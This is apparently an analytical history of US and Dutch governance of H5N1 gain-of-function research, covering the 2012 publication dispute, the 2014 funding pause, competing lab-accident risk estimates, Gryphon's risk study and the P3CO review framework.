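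Keim did not think this mattered much, because scientists are used to questioning other scientists' claims. That reasonably defends the board's handling of the ferret data, which members could read and challenge, but not of the classified briefing, where by Keim's own account they could not check the basis for what they were told. The defence is also weak on whether outsiders could copy the work, since speakers who wanted to publish were poorly placed to give an impartial view. Keim's concession supports the complaint that the meeting was one-sided, but not the stronger charge that officials had designed it to produce a particular vote.

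### Advisers who relied on NIH funding

Many of the board's scientists depended on NIH for research money, and NIH had paid for both experiments. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who had served on the board since it began, was asked whether members might have hesitated to vote against their funder's interests. "I'd be lying if I didn't say that that thought crossed my mind," he replied. He said he had followed his conscience in supporting publication of both papers.

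Anthony Fauci directed the NIH institute that had funded the work and was also a nonvoting member of the board. He called the idea that his institute would retaliate against members for their votes "preposterous". Keim told senators that the board was independent of both the funding agencies and the small community of flu researchers. Imperiale's remark suggests that the board was less independent than Keim claimed. Imperiale may well have voted the same way without an NIH grant, but outsiders can't verify that, and the uncertainty weakens the board's authority even if every member was honest.

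Ehrlich proposed replacing the board with a presidential commission that would have its own staff and budget, the power to call its own meetings and access to security information. Agencies would take only a limited part in discussing projects they had funded. She left open whether agencies should have to follow the commission's advice on funding, so her proposal dealt with the board's dependence more fully than with its lack of power.

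### The researchers' moratorium

While officials looked for a way to share the redacted details, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced on 20 January 2012 that they would pause some of their work. For 60 days, they would not make H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals or experiment with viruses that already spread between ferrets. NIH and other US agencies said they would observe the pause.

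The 60-day pause ran out before the board met in March, and the researchers extended it. Fauci and Inglesby both told senators in April that it should continue. The researchers ended the pause in January 2013, a year after announcing it. Epstein (2025) writes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that by then three leading flu researchers had argued that some countries had met the conditions for resuming work and that others were close.

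The moratorium took effect quickly because it needed no law and no agreement between governments. It gave the WHO time to hold its meeting and the US government time to write new rules. Its weakness was that the researchers whose work raised the concern also decided when to resume. They had announced that the pause would allow time to find "the best solutions", which left others with no clear way to tell whether it had served its purpose.

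### The Dutch export licence

Unlike the NSABB, the Dutch government could require an export licence for Fouchier's paper, because he worked in Rotterdam. The government took the view that sending the paper to an American journal was an export covered by European rules against the spread of biological weapons. According to a presentation published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, Dutch officials saw an export licence as the only tool available to them.

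Fouchier objected, and in mid-April 2012 he said he would submit the revised paper without an export licence, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence before the end of the month. He might have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000 if he had submitted the paper without one, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

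Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, sued the government to establish that scientists should not need an export licence to publish. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013) reported that the court held that publishing without a licence would have broken the European rules. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in mid-2015 but did not rule that Erasmus was right. The appeal judges said the lower court should never have taken the case because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it.

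The litigation therefore left the main legal issue open. Researchers could get a ruling on whether the requirement was lawful only by disobeying it and risking prison. The requirement did let the Dutch government decide whether research could be published, whereas US officials could only make requests. But the government had to use a law designed to control the spread of weapons, and it first applied that law when the research was finished.

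### The policy of 29 March 2012

The US government issued its first DURC policy while the board was meeting. The policy was meant to identify risky projects at the funding stage, as the NSABB had urged in 2007. Federal agencies had to check their current and proposed projects against the policy's lists of agents and experimental effects to decide which were DURC. They then had to assess the risks and benefits of those projects and agree with the researcher or institution on a plan to reduce the risks.

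The plan might change the experiment, tighten laboratory security or settle in advance how the researchers would publish their results. If such measures were not enough, the agency could classify the research, refuse to fund it or ask for voluntary redaction, though the board had just learned that nobody could carry out redaction. The policy gave agencies 60 days to report how many projects fell within its scope and 90 days to report how many were DURC.

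Fauci told the Senate committee that his institute's first search found no DURC among 404 in-house projects and 147 manuscripts, but identified ten cases among 381 outside grants and contracts. Seven of the ten were on influenza. Surveys by NIH investigators had also flagged only a few per cent of projects. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University microbiologist who opposed the H5N1 experiments, told Holtcamp that overseeing so small a share could not "bring science to a stop". The figures support his point about the workload, although they come from an agency judging its own projects. Keim criticised the policy for not requiring disinterested reviewers.

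The policy would have covered the H5N1 experiments if it had existed when the two teams applied for funding. But Epstein notes that it set no higher standard for research that might start a pandemic than for research with much smaller risks.

### After publication

Both papers had been published by the end of June 2012. Osterholm had warned that the board would soon face the same problem again. According to Osterholm's letter, Fouchier told the March meeting about a further result he had left out of his manuscript. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* suggested that this was probably the information the majority wanted kept out of the published version.

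Withholding data did work in a later case. In October 2013, scientists in California reported a new strain of the bacterium that causes botulism, and the strain produced a toxin with no known antidote. According to International Security, they left the genetic sequence out of the published report because they and public health officials feared that terrorists might use it. The scientists themselves favoured withholding the data, so nobody had to persuade them.

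For H5N1, the government turned from publication to funding. In February 2013 the health department began requiring a special review of proposals for research likely to make the virus transmissible among mammals through the air. Officials above the funding agency had to confirm that each project met seven criteria. Among other things, the researchers had to address an important public health problem, show that no safer method could address it, and expect to share their results widely.

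They also had to show that the virus they planned to make could evolve in nature. Epstein considers this the most important criterion. If a virus would never arise naturally, studying it offers little protection, and the research is the only likely source of an outbreak. In August 2013 the department extended the review to H7N9, another bird flu virus, which had begun to kill people in China. The agency could not fund a proposal that the reviewers rejected, so researchers got a binding decision before they began, which the NSABB had never been able to give them. But because results had to be shared widely, reviewers had to settle any doubts about publication in advance, when they could only guess what the experiment would find.

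## The 2014 funding pause and the risk study it waited for

The special review of bird flu proposals had been running for less than two years when the US government stopped new funding for a wider group of experiments. The government had become less confident in laboratories because a series of accidents at federal research facilities came to light during 2014, though it had learned nothing new about H5N1. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) cites those accidents as the reason for weighing the risks and benefits again.

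The best-known incidents happened at the CDC. Lipsitch and Inglesby noted in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015) that staff had let dangerous material leave a high-containment laboratory, believing it was harmless. One batch contained live anthrax bacteria, and a flu sample contained a dangerous bird strain that nobody knew was there. A similar mistake with Ebola virus followed in December, after the pause began.

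None of these accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment. They mattered because defenders of that research had pointed to the skill of the best laboratories, and the CDC's were among the best. The accidents made an escape easier to imagine, though they gave no reason to think the altered viruses were any more lethal.

### What the pause covered

The pause began on 17 October 2014 and covered SARS, MERS and influenza viruses, including seasonal flu strains. The U.S. Government said it chose these viruses because they spread through the air and could cause pandemics. Computer modelling, work on isolated genes and routine monitoring of natural flu viruses could continue.

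A project fell under the pause if someone could have "reasonably anticipated" that it would make one of these viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. This included a project that only aimed to test a natural virus, if the team could foresee that the tests might strengthen it. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* describes the pause more narrowly, as covering projects intended to have these effects. The funding agency decided doubtful cases. The 2017 rules kept the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which government auditors later criticised.

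The strength of the pause depended on who funded the research and how. The government stopped work that it funded by contract, but it could only ask researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. NIH also refused continuation funding, so grant holders who carried on would eventually run out of money. The government also asked researchers with no US funding to pause, but they had no such financial reason to comply. Fouchier had funding from both NIH and the European Union.

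The head of a funding agency could grant an exception by stating in writing that the research was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. NIH at first identified 18 projects that might be affected and wrote to the scientists in charge. Francis Collins, the NIH director, told The New York Times in December 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had since made exceptions for ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Nearly half the halted projects resumed before the government had settled the question it had paused funding to answer.

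### Three years instead of nine months

The U.S. Government planned to spend six months on deliberation and three on writing a policy. The NSABB would draft recommendations, the National Academies would hold a conference on them, and the pause would end when the government adopted new rules. The deliberation actually took 19 months, and writing the policy took another 19.

Much of the early delay came from commissioning the risk study. According to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, NIH awarded the $1.1 million contract to Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm in Maryland, in March 2015, five months into the pause. NSABB approved its guidance for the study, *Framework for Conducting Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), on 5 May. By then the six months set aside for the whole deliberation had run out, and the firm had not yet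 presented a work plan. Gryphon delivered results to the board's working group in November, and the board finished its recommendations in May 2016.

The second delay came after the risk study was complete. The White House issued policy guidance on 9 January 2017, eleven days before a new president took office, but the health department did not adopt a framework based on it until 19 December. Writing the rules took more than six times as long as planned.

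The pause had no expiry date, so it could not run out before new rules were ready, as the flu researchers' 60-day moratorium had in 2012. But this also meant that officials lost nothing by being late, even though the scientists whose projects had stopped lost a great deal. A deadline that officials could extend only by publishing an explanation would have put some of the pressure on them.

The two sides still disagreed after the wait. Lipsitch told the Harvard Chan School (2018) that ending the pause could lead to an accidental pandemic.

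### Two estimates, 40 million times apart

Soon after the pause began, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) had tried to quantify that danger in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They argued that past accidents, which are easier to count than the intentions the NSABB had worried about in 2012, gave a starting point for an estimate.

They started with official reports of accidents with listed dangerous agents in the United States, which recorded four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory operating for one year) at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four containment levels. That gives a chance of about 0.2 per cent a year that somebody in a given laboratory catches what they are working on. In published models, the chance that one person infected with a transmissible flu virus would start uncontrolled spread ranges from 5 to 60 per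 cent. They multiplied the two to get a pandemic risk of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year.

To estimate deaths, they assumed a pandemic would infect 24 to 38 per cent of seven billion people and kill 1 to 60 per cent of those infected, which implies about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The article gave a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion. They later corrected it, but critics and supporters kept repeating the original numbers.

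Fouchier replied in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, which started from the same accident reports and concluded that an infection in his laboratory would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. He objected that an average taken over many laboratories ignored the precautions in his own. His staff handled the virus through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets, worked in pairs with animals, had been vaccinated against H5N1 and would take antiviral drugs after any suspected exposure.

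He estimated how much each precaution reduced the risk. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he set the starting rate at less than one in 70,000 person-years. He divided this by ten for equipment, training and experience, then reduced it by 65 per cent for vaccination and by a further 80 per cent for drugs. With ten workers, this gives one infection every million years. He then divided the 5 to 60 per cent chance of spread by 100 because treated workers would shed less virus, by another 100 because the hospital would quarantine them, and by two because the virus had adapted to ferrets.

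| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Starting chance of an infection, per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | Below 1 in 7,000 |
| After allowing for his laboratory's precautions | Not deducted | Below 1 in 1 million |
| Chance that one infection spreads | 5–60% | 0.00025–0.003% |
| Chance of an infection that spreads, per laboratory-year | 0.01–0.1% | Below 1 in 33 billion |

The estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. Different readings of the accident reports account for a factor of 14. Another factor of 14 comes from vaccines and drugs that prevent infection, for which Fouchier cited clinical studies. The remaining factor of 200,000 is the product of four round numbers, 10, 100, 100 and 2. Fouchier chose these numbers because nobody had measured the real values in a laboratory like his. He gave a reason for each and called them conservative, but he acknowledged that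 no exact figure existed for the effectiveness of individual safety measures.

### Where Fouchier's calculation breaks down

Lipsitch and Inglesby objected to Fouchier's starting rate. Seeing no infections in *N* years of work does not show that the true rate is below 1/*N*. If the rate is *r*, the chance of seeing none is about *e*^(−*rN*), which falls to 5 per cent only when *rN* reaches 3. The data therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above 3/*N*. Fouchier had also excluded bacterial infections but included the years of bacterial work in *N*. If viruses made up a tenth of the work, his upper limit should have been 30/*N* instead of 1/*N*.

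They also accused him of counting some precautions twice. Many workers in the accident reports already had access to vaccines and prompt treatment, so the reported rate partly reflects those protections. And they thought vaccination and drugs together would cut the amount of virus a worker passes on by a factor of five to eight, not 100.

Their most damaging objection was that some exposures go unnoticed. Fouchier multiplied the effects of his safeguards together as if each worked independently of the others, but drugs and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the accident. Suppose one infection in 100 goes unnoticed and then spreads with the original probability of 5 to 60 per cent. The overall chance of spread is then at least 0.05 to 0.6 per cent, which is 200 times Fouchier's figure, however good the quarantine is for the other 99. The CDC accidents were of this kind. Staff sent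 material they thought was safe to people in other laboratories, who had no reason to take precautions.

In *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time* (2015), Lynn Klotz, a scientist at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, also challenged the infection rate. Fouchier answered in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"* (2015) that Klotz had not shown how to adjust the numbers for the precautions in Fouchier's laboratory. This was a fair complaint, because an airtight cabinet must reduce the risk somewhat. Lipsitch and Inglesby also declined to say by how much, and left that to impartial assessors.

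Their own estimate also relied on an unverified assumption, that the altered virus would spread among people as a pandemic strain does. They accepted that a full assessment should multiply the risk by the probability that this was true, and they expected the reduction to be modest. They added that Fouchier could not use the same doubt to lower the risk without also lowering the benefit. The main benefit claimed for the work was identifying wild viruses that health officials should worry about, and if ferret results are a poor guide to how viruses behave in people, they are also a poor guide to which wild viruses are dangerous.

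Fouchier probably showed that his laboratory was safer than average, but not that it was millions of times safer. The estimates were so far apart that the choice of policy depended almost entirely on whose estimate one believed. The government hoped a professional study would narrow the gap.

### How Gryphon built its model

Gryphon had eight months for the study. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) told the NSABB that his team treated the risk of an accident as the product of three quantities: the chance of an infection outside containment, the chance that the resulting outbreak escapes local control, and the harm done by a global outbreak. The team used a different kind of model to estimate each quantity.

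The team analyzed laboratory accidents using fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the failures that could combine to cause it. For example, if an exhaust fan breaks down and sets off an alarm, a proper response from staff prevents harm. An accident therefore requires both the fan and the staff to fail, so the analyst multiplies the two probabilities. When either failure would be enough to cause an accident, the analyst adds them, which is a good approximation if both are rare. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, put the chance of a bad response to the alarm at about 30 times the chance that the fan fails. If, hypothetically, staff mishandled one alarm in 100, the fan would fail about once in 3,000 uses and the accident would occur about once in 300,000.

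Most inputs were uncertain, so the team gave them ranges and ran the calculation repeatedly with values drawn from those ranges. It expressed the results as comparisons, estimating, for example, that work on the SARS virus was about 3% as likely to infect someone as work on seasonal flu (range 2% to 4%), largely because laboratories handle SARS under stricter containment.

A branching model then followed the chain of infection from one person to the next. Early outbreaks often die out by luck, because the first few patients happen to infect nobody. Let *R* be the average number of people each patient infects. If *R* is below 1, the chain always dies out eventually. If *R* is 1.5 and chance alone makes some patients infect more people than others, the probability *q* that a chain dies out satisfies

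*q* = *e*^(1.5 × (*q* − 1)),

which gives *q* ≈ 0.42, so 58 per cent of chains take off. When a few patients do most of the infecting, more chains end early. In one standard model of such unevenness only 33 per cent take off, with the same average of 1.5. This matters for SARS and MERS, which spread very unevenly, so that most infected people pass the virus to nobody. Gryphon's model also allowed for measures that health officials would take against an outbreak.

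To estimate global illness and death from outbreaks that escaped, the team used a common type of epidemic model that divides a population into susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered people and moves them between these groups over time. Estimated deaths rose in direct proportion to the fatality rate, while the effect of transmissibility depended heavily on whether people could keep up measures such as social distancing.

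Casagrande told the board that nobody could translate an increase in transmissibility between caged ferrets into a value of *R* in a human city. Gryphon could calculate what a virus with a given *R* would do, but it could not determine whether the disputed experiments had produced such a virus.

### Why the study gave only relative risk

NIH had asked for the absolute risk, meaning the chance of an accident and its expected toll. Gryphon instead reported how much riskier a modified virus was than a natural one. It did so because the fault trees depended on how often laboratory workers make mistakes, which almost nobody had measured.

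A comparison avoids the problem. Let *P* be the chance of a laboratory infection, *E* the chance that it escapes control and *D* the resulting harm. The ratio of the two risks is

(*P* × *E*₁ × *D*₁) ÷ (*P* × *E*₀ × *D*₀) = (*E*₁ × *D*₁) ÷ (*E*₀ × *D*₀),

where 1 marks the modified virus and 0 the natural one. Workers spill things equally often whatever is in the tube, so the unknown *P* is the same on both sides and cancels out. In one of Casagrande's worked examples, a change to a seasonal flu strain made escape two to three times as likely and multiplied deaths by ten, so the risk rose 20- to 30-fold.

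Cancelling *P* is legitimate for someone who has already decided to study a virus and wants to know whether a modified version needs stronger precautions. But the government was deciding whether such experiments should take place at all. *P* does not cancel in that decision, because if nobody performs the experiment, there are no laboratory accidents to compare with.

Casagrande told a National Academies meeting in 2016 that a hundredfold increase in risk from a very low level might be acceptable, and that much of the disagreement came from differing opinions about the "baseline acceptable risk". No official body had set that baseline, so his team had used the risk of research on the 1918 pandemic virus as a stand-in, reasoning that it must be tolerable because few people were proposing to stop that research.

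Even this benchmark changed between the draft and the final report, because the team allowed for the immunity that people now have to relatives of the 1918 virus. The estimated risk of the 1918 virus fell, and a later pandemic strain replaced it as the most dangerous natural one. The later strain was about a tenth as deadly but would cause more than 100 times as many infections, which makes it at least ten times as harmful. The same experiment could therefore look alarming compared with one benchmark and ordinary compared with the other.

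### What the study found

According to the draft results, only one kind of modified flu virus that researchers were likely to make would carry more pandemic risk than every known natural strain. That virus would spread as well as a pandemic virus and kill at least 5 per cent of the people it infected. Other modifications often increased risk, but from a lower starting level. Making the SARS or MERS virus more transmissible would also raise the risk considerably, though scientists had no suitable animal test for that trait.

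Most laboratory infections, even with the most contagious flu viruses, would not cause an outbreak. Gryphon estimated that about 2 per cent of infections with seasonal flu would cause a local outbreak and that about 20 per cent of local outbreaks would become global, which gives each infection a 0.4 per cent chance of causing a global outbreak. This is far below the 5 to 60 per cent that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used. Much of the difference seems to come from Gryphon's assumption that laboratories monitor their workers' health and isolate those who may be infected.

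The study also assessed deliberate acts. A thief or a disgruntled employee who secretly infected a member of the public would bypass that monitoring, making an outbreak much more likely. Gryphon calculated that one such event every 50 to 200 years would match the total risk from accidents. It concluded from past thefts and similar incidents that security deserved as much attention as safety.

To assess the benefits, the team contacted every author who had published an argument for or against the research and interviewed scientists and public health specialists. It judged that several types of gain-of-function work, including some that make flu viruses more transmissible, were critical for vaccines, drugs or surveillance, and that safer methods could work as well for other purposes. These judgements were qualitative, so nobody could subtract the risks from the benefits to get a net figure.

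Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked for a tougher comparison, between the benefits of these experiments and what the same money could achieve if spent on the best alternative, such as better vaccines or monitoring. They pointed out that no one had ever identified a pandemic flu strain before its pandemic began, so the claimed benefit for surveillance had no confirmed successes.

### The "already published" rule

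Gryphon also assessed whether someone could misuse published findings, a question the NSABB had considered in 2011 and 2012. It asked whether a result could help someone cause harm, and then whether methods for achieving it had already been published. If they had, Gryphon treated the information risk as already realised. By this rule, new flu experiments carried minimal information risk, because scientists had published methods for nearly everything of concern. Experiments on the coronaviruses still carried significant information risk.

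It makes sense to count only what a new paper adds, because suppressing the tenth description of a method does little if the other nine are in libraries. Kawaoka had made the same argument in defence of his own work.

But the rule treats publication as all or nothing. Gryphon noted in its own tables that some of the published flu methods required skill in molecular biology. A later paper that made the same result possible with less skill would help people whom the earlier papers had not helped. The team said it considered how simple a method was, yet it based its conclusion for flu on the fact that the methods had been published. Kathleen Vogel's criticism of the NSABB over tacit knowledge applies here too.

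Under this rule, each disputed publication also lowers the measured risk of the next and so helps justify it, even if the first was a mistake. In 2012 a divided board recommended publishing Fouchier's paper, partly because the board had no workable way to redact it. Four years later, papers like his counted as evidence that further flu research could reveal little dangerous information.

### Klotz's sum

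Gryphon released its report of about a thousand pages in December 2015, and the public had less than a month to comment before the NSABB met. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015) discussed only the chapter on accidents. He complained that the chapter gave no sources for much of its data and did not account for the recent accidents at the CDC.

He then used Gryphon's numbers to calculate the absolute risk, which the firm's report had estimated only roughly. Gryphon's team knew of no laboratory infections in about 100 flu laboratories over 20 years, but supposed that three might have gone unrecorded. From this it concluded that an accident in one of these laboratories might start a global outbreak once every 750 to 5,000 years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's formula gives the same figure, three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years, as the upper limit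 when none have been observed. Klotz thought the true number was higher, because a laboratory worker who catches seasonal flu will usually assume it came from a child or a colleague.

Still, he accepted the figure of three. He applied it to a laboratory that works on bird flu viruses able to spread through the air, with the precautions used for SARS:

(3 ÷ 2,000) × 0.03 × 0.004 = 0.00000018, or about one pandemic in 5.6 million laboratory-years.

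If a pandemic infected a quarter of the world and killed 5 per cent of those infected, about 90 million people would die. The expected toll is then 16.4 deaths per laboratory-year. Klotz remarked that no ethics board would approve a study of human volunteers that was expected to kill 16 people a year. He objected to Gryphon quoting intervals between outbreaks, because "once in thousands of years" sounds safe when the number of deaths is left out.

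He suspected that even 16.4 was 50 times too low. He argued that an infected researcher could start a pandemic directly, so Gryphon should not have included a separate 2 per cent chance of a local outbreak. This correction is doubtful because Gryphon's 2 per cent reflects the monitoring and isolation of workers. Removing it means assuming that an infected worker goes home and mixes with people as usual. The right figure depends on how often infections go unnoticed, as it did in Fouchier's calculation, and Gryphon had no good data on that.

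The three estimates are easier to compare if the same 90 million deaths follow in each case.

| Estimate | Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | Expected deaths per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 to 90,000 |
| Klotz, from Gryphon's figures | 1 in 5.6 million | 16 |
| Fouchier | Below 1 in 33 billion | Below 0.003 |

Whether 16 deaths a year is too many depends on what the research achieves. Flu pandemics have arisen naturally about every 30 years. If each killed a million people, the average would be about 33,000 deaths a year, and a laboratory with Klotz's risk would save more lives than it took if it prevented one in 2,000 of those deaths, which is conceivable. At the lower end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, the laboratory would have to prevent more than a quarter of them, and at the upper end even preventing all of them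 would not make up for the deaths it caused. Klotz's comparison with an ethics board assumes that the research saves no lives.

Others also took absolute figures from Gryphon's report, although Gryphon had warned against relying on them. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* used the report's annual probability of 0.002 to 0.1 per cent that an accident in US research of this kind would cause a pandemic. It doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover the rest of the world, which gave 0.016 to 0.8 per cent. The upper figure implies one pandemic every 125 years. Policymakers and analysts needed an absolute number, so they used whatever they could derive, without repeating the warnings about the data.

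### The data nobody had collected

Ritterson and Casagrande called the gaps in the evidence "large and stunning". Human error was the main cause of laboratory accidents in their model, yet they found only one set of error rates measured in anything like a biological laboratory, from a survey of animal bites among veterinary technicians. They took the other rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power. The United States had no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents and near misses, and the number of its high-containment laboratories was unknown.

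They contrasted this with aviation. In 1974 an airliner crashed near Washington, killing 92 people, a few weeks after another airline's crew had nearly crashed for the same reason. That airline had warned only its own pilots. The aviation authorities then set up a system for reporting mistakes without blame, and airline accident rates have since fallen to about a third of their level in the early 1970s. Reporting was only one of many improvements over those decades, so it can't explain the whole decline, but it gave analysts the kind of data that Gryphon lacked.

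Ritterson and Casagrande thought $5 million a year would do much to fill the gaps in biology. That was about 0.1 per cent of the budget of the NIH institute that had funded the H5N1 experiments. They expected laboratories to resist, because an institution that reports every mistake may look more dangerous than one that reports none.

The government stopped the experiments for three years and paid for a risk model, but it did not start the measurements of human error that the model most needed. This was the pause's most serious failure as an interim measure. Some of the measurements could have begun in 2014 and produced results before the pause ended. When it ended, experts still could not say how likely an accident was, and Gryphon's own staff wrote that this uncertainty had distracted people from the policy questions.

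### What the NSABB did with the study

Gryphon presented its results to the board on 7 January 2016. NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* lists both Inglesby and Fouchier on the panel that discussed them, so board members heard from both sides of the earlier dispute. This was an improvement on March 2012, when the main speakers had all wanted publication.

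The board's working group revised its draft after that meeting and again after a National Academies symposium in March. Kanabrocki, the group's co-chair, presented the last version on 24 May (*NSABB Working Group Draft Report*, 2016), and the board approved it. NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. The board called this subset "gain-of-function research of concern" and defined it as work likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly virulent and highly transmissible, with the capacity to spread uncontrollably among people.

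These two traits match the combination Gryphon had found most dangerous. The board did not adopt the 5 per cent fatality rate or any other number. It also set no level of acceptable risk, although Casagrande had told policymakers that they could not settle the matter from his results without one. It recommended that a panel with varied expertise review each such proposal before anyone funded it, and accepted that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify their risks. It also wanted the government to find ways to oversee privately funded work.

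The study therefore helped the board decide which experiments to examine, but not which to allow. Reviewers would have to decide that case by case, with no better estimate of the probability of an accident than Gryphon's. The board recommended a national database of accidents and near misses, partly at Gryphon's urging. According to Ritterson and Casagrande, the White House guidance of January 2017 did not address the lack of data.

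### Selgelid's ethical spectrum

NIH had also commissioned an ethical analysis for the board from Michael Selgelid, a bioethicist at Monash University. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, cited the large gap between the Lipsitch and Fouchier estimates as a sign of how hard it was to measure the risk, even for accidents, where historical records exist. He did not try to choose between them. He proposed a way of judging research that included the quality of the evidence as one of several considerations.

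Selgelid's framework has eight dimensions. Four concern the experiment: how important the research question is, whether the expected benefits are proportionate to the risks, whether the researchers have reduced those risks as far as they can, and whether the remaining risks could be managed. Three concern the people affected: whether the benefits and burdens fall fairly, whether the decision is democratic, and whether other countries have had a say, because a pandemic that starts in one country can kill people in others. The eighth is the strength of the evidence behind these judgements.

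A study does better or worse on each of these rather than passing or failing, and overall it falls somewhere on a spectrum from praiseworthy to unacceptable. In the special review of H5N1 proposals, by contrast, a project had to meet all seven criteria.

The spectrum is useful when nobody can defend a precise number. Two reviewers who disagree a thousandfold about the probability of an accident may still agree that one proposal has a safer alternative and another does not. The spectrum also includes considerations that an expected death toll leaves out, such as whether the people who would die in a pandemic could ever have benefited from the research. But a high rating on one dimension can make up for low ratings on others, so a determined advocate can defend almost any project by stressing its importance. Funding agencies also have to approve or reject each proposal, and Selgelid deliberately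 set no threshold for approval.

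## The P3CO framework: case-by-case review behind a vague threshold

The funding pause ended for the health department (HHS) in December 2017, when it adopted rules that largely followed the NSABB's 2016 report. HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), usually called the P3CO framework after "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight", replaced a halt on whole groups of experiments with a review of individual proposals. It covered only research that HHS was considering funding. No other department wrote equivalent rules, so the 2014 pause stayed in force for the rest of the government, as Epstein points out.

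### One proposal's route through the review

One of the first projects to go through the process concerned how bird flu viruses spread among mammals. ASPR, the HHS preparedness office that coordinates the reviews, describes the project's history on its web page *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*. Scientific reviewers judged the project worthwhile in 2013, and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that had paid for the H5N1 experiments, funded it. The 2014 pause then stopped the disputed experiments, and the money went to other work under the same award.

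Under the 2017 framework, the funder had to decide whether a proposal was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen (ePPP). At NIAID, a programme officer flagged possible cases and a committee decided which to refer. The framework kept the NSABB's test of high transmissibility and high virulence but exempted viruses found in nature and viruses that researchers modified during surveillance or vaccine development. NIAID had less to decide than usual here, because the project had already been singled out during the pause.

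In 2018 NIAID referred the project to HHS, with an analysis of its risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks. A group of officials from fields such as biosafety, law and ethics then judged it against eight criteria:

1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
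4. No feasible and equally effective method would answer the question with less risk.
5. The researchers and their institution have shown that they can work safely and securely, and can respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
6. The researchers are likely to communicate the results responsibly.
7. The type of funding allows the government and the institution to manage risks and oversee the work throughout.
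8. The research is ethically justifiable.

Two of these loosened the 2013 rules for bird flu research. A pathogen no longer had to be one that could evolve in nature, because, as Epstein notes, a pathogen that did not evolve in nature might also start a pandemic. The word "responsibly" also left room to withhold some results, whereas the earlier rules had required sharing them widely.

Epstein also wondered whether reviewers could offset a weak score on one criterion with a strong score on another. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which wrote the guidance behind the framework, said that projects "should satisfy" its principles, while HHS described them only as criteria to guide a decision. But a later passage of the framework requires reviewers to find research unacceptable if it fails any of the eight criteria, which leaves little room for such offsetting.

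The group found the bird flu project acceptable with changes that would increase its benefits and reduce its risks. It concluded that no safer method would work as well. NIAID wrote the changes into the terms of the award and released the money in 2019, and its support ended in August 2020. The disputed experiments were on hold for more than four years and then funded for at most 20 months.

NIAID did not have to accept the group's advice. The National Security Council had decided that only the funding agency could award money or attach conditions to it, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. A rejection had been final in the 2013 reviews. The change made little practical difference, because NIAID never funded experiments that the group had rejected.

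### Four referrals in seven years

ASPR lists only four projects that reached the review group, all of them referred by NIAID.

| Year referred | Project | Review group's finding | NIAID's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne spread of H7N9 bird flu | Acceptable with changes | Released the funds in 2019 |
| 2018 | Spread of bird flu viruses among mammals | Acceptable with changes | Released the funds in 2019 |
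| 2019 | Influenza research centres | ePPP parts unacceptable as proposed | Funded only the other parts |
| 2024 | Unpublished; mainly ePPP work | ePPP parts unacceptable as proposed | Funded none of it |

Accounts of the 2019 project differ. GAO reported that the group found it acceptable with extra precautions, and that NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an ePPP. If GAO is right, the funder was stricter than the reviewers. On either account, NIH did not pay for the ePPP work.

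Epstein writes that the people who helped devise the policy found the total of four "quite surprising". Two of those projects, referred in 2018, were left over from the pause, so funders identified two new ones in seven years.

Very little research of this kind may have existed. The definition was narrow, and officials at the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told GAO that their agencies had not funded any. Scientists may also have stopped proposing such experiments after watching others wait years for a decision. The 2014 pause had halted 21 projects, but it also covered experiments whose results would be far from pandemic-capable, so those projects do not show that NIH later missed any research that met the definition.

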